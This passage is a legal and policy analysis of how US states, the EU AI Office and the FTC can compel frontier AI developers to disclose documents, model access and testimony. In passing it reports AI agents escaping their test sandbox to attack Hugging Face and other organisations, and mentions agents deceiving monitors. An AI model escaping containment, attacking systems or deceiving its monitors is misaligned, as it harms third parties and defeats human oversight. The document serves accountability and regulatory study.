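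Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. OpenAI denies any connection between its products and the shooting.

### What the eight lawsuits could uncover

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The attorneys general, who come from both parties, coordinated the lawsuits but each filed in their own state's courts, according to The Free Press Journal. They accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violence. Mint's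 *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 15 October.

A lawsuit gives the states access to discovery, in which each side can obtain the other's evidence. They can request documents, send the company written questions and question its staff under oath. Their requests must be proportionate and relevant to the claims and defences in the case. The consumer claims depend largely on what OpenAI knew when it called ChatGPT safe, so the states could seek internal test results, staff warnings, users' complaints and records of decisions to release a model. Under the nuisance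 claim, they could ask how often harmful conversations occurred.

A federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, despite the company's objections about users' privacy. State courts could order something similar.

The states also want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). This demand is unusual in a consumer case. If a judge lets it go forward, the states could argue that they need OpenAI's research on automating AI development and its tests of whether models follow human intentions. OpenAI will probably reply that neither has much to do with how ChatGPT interacts with teenagers. It could make the same objection to a request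 for the Hugging Face logs, which mostly concern a research model that consumers never used.

OpenAI can ask each court to dismiss the case, and perhaps to pause discovery while it decides. It can also seek protective orders that let the states' lawyers read sensitive documents but not publish them. A settlement would end discovery, though the states could make disclosure one of its terms. Minnesota did this with the tobacco industry in 1998, and millions of pages of internal company documents became public. Because the eight cases are separate, OpenAI has to persuade eight judges, and a document it withholds in Iowa may still be disclosed in Kansas.

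### Compliance so far

Most of what developers file under SB 53 is confidential, so outsiders can check compliance only against the documents that companies must publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

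The dispute shows that critics can judge a company against its published framework, but that much depends on the wording, which the company writes. An attorney general pursuing such a complaint would need internal records to establish what the company tested and why it thought the safeguards unnecessary.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. Because the law covers so few developers, the summary may contain little more than a count.

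### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to IAPP, sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later. Illinois also legislated despite strong opposition from the administration, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

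An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The three frontier laws are nearly alike, so opponents of state regulation have a weak case against them when they argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state-level model, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until audits begin. The opponents' case would become stronger if other states added their own deadlines or audits. Supporters of state action reply that Congress may take years. Kansas' attorney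 general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath".

A company could also challenge the laws under the Constitution. It might argue that California is regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised elsewhere. A free speech argument may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could object in the same way to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. The state would find it easier to defend a requirement to report the facts of an incident confidentially.

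All three states have prepared for a federal system. California's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state might receive none. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also included independent audits. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would violate state law. A state could therefore make qualifying voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that opted into it.

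## The European Union's requests for information and model access

Under its AI Act, the European Union can demand far more from a frontier developer than the few documents that California, New York and Illinois require it to file. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also test a model, order changes to it and fine its developer. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, and the Commission sent its first formal requests that month. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have tested a model, ordered changes or fined a developer under these powers.

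The Commission's AI Office does most of the work of requesting information and model access. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops and markets a model, must appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The Commission can therefore send requests to someone in the EU even when the records it wants are held outside it.

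### What developers must keep on file

Regulators can more easily demand a document that the law already requires a provider to keep. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must maintain technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, the data and computing power used, and its evaluation results. The provider must also tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

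Article 55 adds safety duties for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the EU's legal category for the most capable models. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Its provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of control;
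- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

The Act says little about how to do this, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that refused to sign. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. The Commission's guidelines warn such companies to expect more requests for information.

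The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to create many of the records a regulator would want after an incident. For each of its most capable models, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what safeguards it has applied and what any external evaluators found. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The signatory must also record the key decisions in its risk assessment. It must keep its descriptions of the model, the tests and the safeguards for at least ten years after release.

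The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

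The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it should have explained the chain of events and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The three American states ask only for a short statement. The Code's deadlines do not cover an agent that leaves its sandbox without causing serious harm, although a company may have to include data on near misses when it reports a related incident.

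OpenAI seems to have told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack well within five days. It announced the attack two days after the internal alert about its own agents, and *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, via ARY News, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. Australia, by contrast, did not hear about the Medicare breach for weeks.

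### Structured dialogue and the request for information

Before formally requesting information, the AI Office can hold an optional structured dialogue with a provider to learn which records exist and what they are called, which helps it draft a precise request. Article 101 sets no specific fine for declining to take part, but Article 53 obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary.

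The next step is the request for information, or RFI. According to the text of Article 91 published by the European Commission, an RFI must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one for each request. Article 101 provides for a fine for ignoring a request, though the Commission doesn't have to mention that fine in the request.

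The Commission can use an RFI to obtain the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The second category could be very broad. Suppose the Commission wanted to know whether OpenAI had properly managed the risk that its agents would escape. The company's report on the model might describe the sandbox, but the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the test continue would be better evidence of how OpenAI handled the risk in practice. The Commission could argue that it needed both. OpenAI could reply that a particular message or log was unnecessary. The outcome would depend on how closely the Commission had tied the request to one of the company's duties.

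A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send an RFI. In that case, the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

Article 91 has two significant gaps. It covers only the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to demand an external evaluator's notes or the records of a company that an AI agent attacked. It also lets the provider choose who answers, including its lawyers, although the provider remains responsible if the reply is wrong. Articles 91 to 93 do not require any individual employee to answer the Commission's questions.

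People other than the model's provider can also volunteer information to the AI Office. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the provider has broken the AI Act, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint could lead to a request for information. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* also describes a channel for whistleblowers.

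### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it gathered through RFIs is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. It can start a systemic-risk evaluation without sending an RFI first, for example after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In both cases, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the board's approval.

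Besides an API and source code, Article 92 allows access through other "appropriate technical means and tools". The Commission set out what this means in detailed rules adopted on 20 July, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access it demands may include:

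- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
- any access that the provider gives its own employees.

The access the Commission can request is at least as broad as the "employee-like access" Altman promised to evaluators, and the company would have to provide it. The Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A request for the weights might be hard to justify if the Commission only wanted to know whether a chatbot refused certain questions, but it would be easier to justify for a study of why an agent had deceived its monitors.

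The decision can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, because a provider could otherwise technically comply while making proper testing impossible. For example, its connection could be so slow that a test of hundreds of agents would take months. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

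The Commission may use its own staff or appoint independent experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or resources, and any contract with an AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and other organisations have recently assessed OpenAI's models, and the Commission would have to take this work for OpenAI into account. The work would not automatically exclude them, but the developer under evaluation could object to their appointment.

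### Ordering changes or withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can use what it learns to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 (on documentation and EU representatives), reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively binding because Article 101 provides for fines if a provider doesn't carry them out.

Article 93 lets the Commission order compliance with the documentation rules directly, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, it would therefore probably have to evaluate the model before ordering a stronger sandbox. Even without an evaluation, it could still fine the company for breaching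 Article 55.

A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act and that there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

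### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Lawfare mistakenly gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that ignore an RFI or refuse access for an evaluation, which would make the maximum fine €200 million for the same provider. Article 101 applies the 3% cap to four types of misconduct: breaking the Act's rules for model providers, failing to answer an RFI or answering it badly, failing to carry out a measure, and refusing access to a model. The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), which, according to Mondaq, applies to companies that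 give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about AI systems.

The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. A late answer would be very unlikely to lead to the maximum fine.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted evidence, but may not pass it on to the company. If the company appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

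Article 101 refers once to a "periodic penalty payment", a fine that grows each day until a company complies, but it does not establish such a payment or set a rate for it. The Commission therefore lacks a clear way to fine a company for each day it delays its answer, and would have to go through the full procedure to impose a single fine.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. In one set, it asked about the safety and security of models, independent external evaluation, and how companies monitor models after release. In the other, it asked how companies comply with copyright rules and what content they used for training.

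Reports disagree on when the requests went out. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August, citing a spokesman, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. The later date must therefore be wrong for at least some requests. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, who wrote about the Commission's aims that weekend, according to Boursorama. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September.

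It is also unclear which companies received which set. Boursorama and Borak describe more than 30 companies receiving requests on both subjects, but don't say how the requests were divided among them. According to Mondaq, the 30 or more companies received only the questions on copyright and training data, and had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not say how many companies received the safety set or name them.

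In September Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). In November she said the August requests had gone to all the main AI companies and focused on safety.

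OpenAI and Anthropic most likely received the safety questions, while most of the other companies received the copyright questions. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, so they do not match Mondaq's description of companies that had avoided informal talks with the Commission. This would also explain why Virkkunen said that some companies in dialogue had received no request, because the exemption may have applied only to the copyright questions. The Commission has not confirmed this.

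The Commission has not published its requests for information or the companies' answers, so the public does not know whether it asked for existing documents, such as incident logs, or only for descriptions of each company's practices. The difference matters because a company can describe a monitoring system accurately without revealing that staff ignored one of its alerts.

### The questions of 6 November

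By October, several outlets were reporting that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the cases as a test of the new rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

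These appear to be the August requests. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the RFIs covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same subjects as in August. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office sent the requests on the advice of the scientific panel, which met on 9 October. If they were the August requests, that meeting came too late to have prompted them.

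The Commission asked specifically about the incidents on Friday 6 November, as Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon a few days later. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists what it wanted to know from OpenAI and Anthropic:

- how many incidents there had been;
- what kinds of incident had occurred in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
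- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

Virkkunen said that both companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that these and other companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The reports probably also lacked the comparisons the Commission needed, because each report covers a single incident, whereas the November questions asked about the whole series.

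Nothing published so far shows whether the November questions were formal RFIs under Article 91. ECO calls them a request from the AI Office. Virkkunen described the August RFIs as requests made under the AI Act, but called the November questions "specific questions, more questions". Neither newspaper mentions a legal basis, a deadline or a warning about fines, all of which a formal RFI must contain. The November questions may have been follow-ups under the August requests, new RFIs or part of an informal dialogue.

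Whether the questions were formal would affect what the Commission can do next. If they were, it could fine a company that failed to answer them, or treat an inadequate answer as a reason to evaluate the company's model. If they were informal, it would probably have to repeat them in a formal request for information before doing either, unless it evaluated the model to investigate a systemic risk.

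Virkkunen said that all companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. Asked what might follow, she told ECO that RFIs always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. Her answer suggests that no formal investigation had begun, despite the October headlines. No further step appears to have become public by early December.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

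Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

The companies have a good argument under Article 2. The Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, but excludes research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market. If that exclusion applies, OpenAI had no duty under Article 55 to assess the research model's risks or report what it did.

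A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a different interpretation, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, since the exclusion seems designed for experiments that stay in the laboratory. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face's servers. The Commission would also have to persuade a court that an escaped model counts as a model on the market.

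The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by concentrating on OpenAI's commercial models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. If OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, it already had to assess the model's systemic risks, including risks from its development. The Commission could then ask about the sandbox, the monitoring and the alerts, because those safeguards applied to both models. The Commission would find it harder to demand access to the deactivated research model itself.

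The argument would matter less if OpenAI answered. Companies often cooperate with a regulator while reserving the right to dispute its authority. If OpenAI refused, the question could reach the Court of Justice. A ruling there would settle it for every developer, but would probably take several years.

### Requests and inspections for AI products

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office stronger investigative powers over certain AI systems. In the Act, a model is the underlying technology and a system is the product built with it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's models. The new powers cover systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the model. They also cover AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

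Under the new Article 75a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can ask for information in two ways. The first is a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, though it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. The second is a request by decision, which is binding. When making one, the Office must tell the company about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers and about the company's right to ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

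A simple request suits a regulator that wants quick answers and expects cooperation. The risk of a fine for lying makes the answers more reliable than those in ordinary correspondence. A cautious company may still wait for a decision, so that it can show its customers or business partners that it had to share their data. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions.

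The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU. Its officials may copy records, seal rooms, ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. If a company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help the officials, with police support where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot question whether the investigation is needed. The Office can order a company to preserve documents.

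It would be difficult to use these powers to investigate an escaped agent. They are for enforcing the rules on AI products, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A test of an unreleased research model has little connection with any of these rules. If an inspection of a product uncovered evidence about the underlying model, the AI Office could probably use it, because Article 75a allows the Office to use the information for the purposes of the whole Act.

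### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The Commission already had some of these powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table compares the DSA with the two sets of powers in the AI Act.

| | DSA, largest platforms | AI Act, model providers | AI Act, certain AI systems |
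|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Simple request or decision | RFI | Simple request or decision |
| Interviews | Anyone who consents, and staff during inspections | No power | Staff during inspections |
| Inspection of premises | Yes | No power | Yes, within the EU |
| Order to preserve records | Yes | No power | Yes |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms | The model, including code and weights | The system, with explanations |
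| Maximum fine for an incomplete or misleading answer | 1% of turnover | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

Under the DSA, the Commission can formally interview only people who agree to it. During an inspection, however, officials can require the company to explain its systems and can question any member of staff. The Commission may also send written questions to other people likely to know about a suspected breach, such as a supplier.

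Articles 91 to 93 contain none of these powers. If the Commission wanted to know why OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, it could ask the company in writing but could not visit the office or question the people on call. It also cannot order a company to preserve records, which is a weakness because an investigator might want temporary logs or chat messages that the Code does not require the company to keep. However, the AI Act gives the Commission more access to the technology than the DSA does, and a model provider risks a larger fine for a bad answer than a platform does under the DSA.

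The DSA has also given the Commission practice in questioning companies about AI. In March 2024 it asked eight services, including Bing, TikTok and X, how they were reducing risks from generative AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising*. Bing did not respond to this voluntary request, as Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context* reports. On 17 May the Commission sent Bing a binding request, giving it until 27 May to respond and warning of possible sanctions.

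The Commission sometimes uses both laws against the same problem. On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that on the same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they prevented such apps from spreading. The AI Office and national authorities share responsibility for enforcing the ban.

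The DSA would be much less useful after another Hugging Face attack. It covers the risks that large online services pose to their users and society, which would rarely include a security failure in a developer's private test.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models.

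Lawfare considers the Office significantly under-resourced, citing a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That figure is not directly comparable with the safety unit's staffing, because other units also deal with these models. But the Office must now analyse answers from more than 30 companies, process incident reports and supervise AI products as well. A full investigation of one serious incident could take more people and computing power than METR needed for its partial investigation.

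Hiring outside experts would help, but few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have recently worked with the developers. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the technology publisher Heise. The Commission will need these environments if it wants to examine a model's weights or remove its safeguards.

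The Commission has been willing to impose large fines on American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. But its enforcement can be slow. It opened its first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025. At that pace, a case opened against a model developer in early 2027 would end in early 2029.

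## The Federal Trade Commission's demands for documents and testimony

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a statute from 1914 to question AI developers, whereas the European Commission uses a law that the EU wrote for AI. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law across most of the American economy, and it can demand information from a frontier developer on the same terms as from a hotel chain or a pharmacy. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and then testimony from Anthropic's executives.

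### Industry studies and investigations

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file written reports on their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. The agency uses these reports to study a market and publish findings. To investigate a possible violation of the law, it can issue a civil investigative demand (CID) for documents and testimony, which it can use as evidence if it sues.

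In January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. O'Brien reports in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* that Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, wanted to know whether these ties gave dominant firms undue influence or privileged access. A year later, FTC staff published a report describing how the cloud companies had gained access to sensitive technical information, while the developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

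In September 2025, the FTC issued orders that dealt more directly with safety, requesting information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they approved characters, and how they made money from users' attention. A regulator can therefore ask about safeguard tests without alleging that a safeguard failed.

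These orders are compulsory even though the FTC issues them for a study. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that a company official must swear to each report, and that the FTC can sue a company that doesn't comply. Daily penalties can begin after a 30-day grace period, but at roughly $700 a day they would have little effect on a frontier developer.

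The same article describes orders that the FTC sent on 28 October 2026 to nine companies that may use personal data to set prices or pay. Federal agencies normally need approval from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more companies, so the FTC tends to stop at nine and probably did so here. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) notes that the agency defined "document" to include chats, direct messages, employees' own devices, and material on generative AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude. If the FTC used this definition in an order to an AI developer, it could obtain an engineer's conversation with the company's own chatbot about a safety alert.

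OpenAI received a civil investigative demand (CID) in 2023. Inc. Russia, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes it as a 20-page demand about how the company assessed the risks of its models, including damage to people's reputations. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had handled personal data carelessly or harmed people when ChatGPT made false statements about them. It also asked about a bug that had exposed some subscribers' payment details in March 2023. The demand became public only because The Washington Post obtained a copy. No lawsuit or settlement appears to have followed, and the FTC has not published OpenAI's answers.

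Section 6(b) orders, which the FTC uses to conduct studies, typically lead to reports, and the reports to investigations and litigation, according to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026). A careful company therefore responds to an order as if its answers will be used in a case against it.

### From a vote to a court order

Before the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, its commissioners must pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands on a particular subject. The subject can be very broad. In November 2023 they voted 3–0 for a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI or claim to use it. While such a resolution is in force, staff investigating an AI company don't need a new vote for each demand.

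A civil investigative demand (CID) needs the signature of only one commissioner, who cannot delegate the signing. The CID must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. It must also describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and set a return date by which the company must respond.

The company's lawyers must then meet FTC staff, and the two sides usually negotiate whose files the company will search, for what period, with which search terms, and in what order it will deliver the results. Senior staff can narrow the demand or extend the return date. For an AI incident, much of this negotiation would probably concern logs. METR needed a model's help to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, so FTC staff might accept a sample of the transcripts along with the developer's summary. They would have to decide whether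 to trust the developer's choice of sample.

A company that still objects can petition to limit or quash the demand. The FTC's own commissioners rule on the petition and usually deny it. They consider only objections the company raised at the meeting with staff. Petitions are normally public, which deters companies that want to keep an investigation quiet, though OpenAI and Anthropic had little secrecy left to protect by October 2026.

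The table applies the FTC's standard timetable to a demand served on 14 October, the day the agency sent the two companies their CIDs. Staff can extend the first two deadlines.

| Step | Standard deadline | Date for a demand served on 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with FTC staff | 14 days after service | 28 October |
| Petition to limit or quash | 20 days after service, or the return date if that is earlier | 3 November |
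| Commissioners' ruling on the petition | 40 days after the petition | 13 December at the latest |
| Application to a federal court | None | After the company fails to comply |

Neither company appears to have filed a public petition by early December, so they were probably complying or still negotiating.

If a company ignores a CID, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the company can repeat its objections there. Disobeying the court's order is contempt, and the FTC Act also makes it a crime punishable by up to one year in prison.

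### The test in *Morton Salt*

Judges rarely refuse to enforce these demands, mainly because of the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later told them to file detailed reports showing how they were complying. The producers called this a fishing expedition. The Court upheld the demand and compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or just to make sure nobody is breaking the law.

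Under *Morton Salt*, a demand is valid if it meets three conditions:

- the investigation is within the agency's authority;
- the demand is not too indefinite;
- the information is reasonably relevant to the investigation.

The Court added that a demand could still be unlawful if it was so sweeping and so unrelated to the subject of the inquiry that it exceeded the power to investigate. Later courts have made it hard for companies to resist a demand on the ground that complying would be burdensome. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court held that a company must show the demand would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations.

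The FTC could almost certainly defend a request for every message about the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's responders let a test of hacking ability continue. The request would cover one event over a short period, and the messages would show what the company knew. A request for all research on training since 2020 would be harder to defend, because most of that research is unrelated to the incidents.

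*Morton Salt* also limits when a company can dispute the FTC's legal theory, because a judge asked to enforce a CID does not normally decide whether the company broke the law, or even whether the law clearly covers its conduct. The FTC can therefore obtain many documents even when its theory is doubtful.

### Sworn testimony and false answers

With a CID for testimony, the FTC can name an individual or have the company choose someone to answer questions on listed subjects. The witness testifies under oath before an FTC investigator, in private, and may bring a lawyer. A witness can decline to answer to avoid self-incrimination, but the agency can seek an immunity order, which compels the answer and prevents prosecutors from using it against the witness. The European Commission lacks this power to compel testimony under the AI Act's rules for model providers. The FTC could use it to question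 the OpenAI staff who were on call on 27 June.

The FTC has no power to call witnesses for Congress, so CBS News was mistaken when it reported in October that the agency could compel Anthropic and OpenAI to testify "before Congress". A congressional committee has to issue its own subpoena, and Democrats will control those subpoenas from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A committee may also ask the FTC for material the agency has collected, and the agency must then notify the company that supplied it.

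Lying to the FTC is much riskier than refusing to answer. Perjury, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency, and corruptly obstructing an agency's proceeding each carry up to five years in prison. Destroying or falsifying a record to impede a federal investigation carries up to 20 years.

Prosecutors have used the obstruction offence against a technology executive who hid a security incident. In 2016 the FTC was investigating Uber's data security and had sent the company a CID asking about unauthorised access to users' data. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, testified that November and learned ten days later that hackers had stolen data on 57 million people. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to keep quiet, and Sullivan concealed the theft from the FTC. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received three years' probation. An AI developer's head of safety would run a similar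 risk by concealing a new incident from the agency during the present investigation.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). The New York Post had first reported the investigation. A senior official, unnamed in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), said the agency planned to demand information and compel executives to testify.

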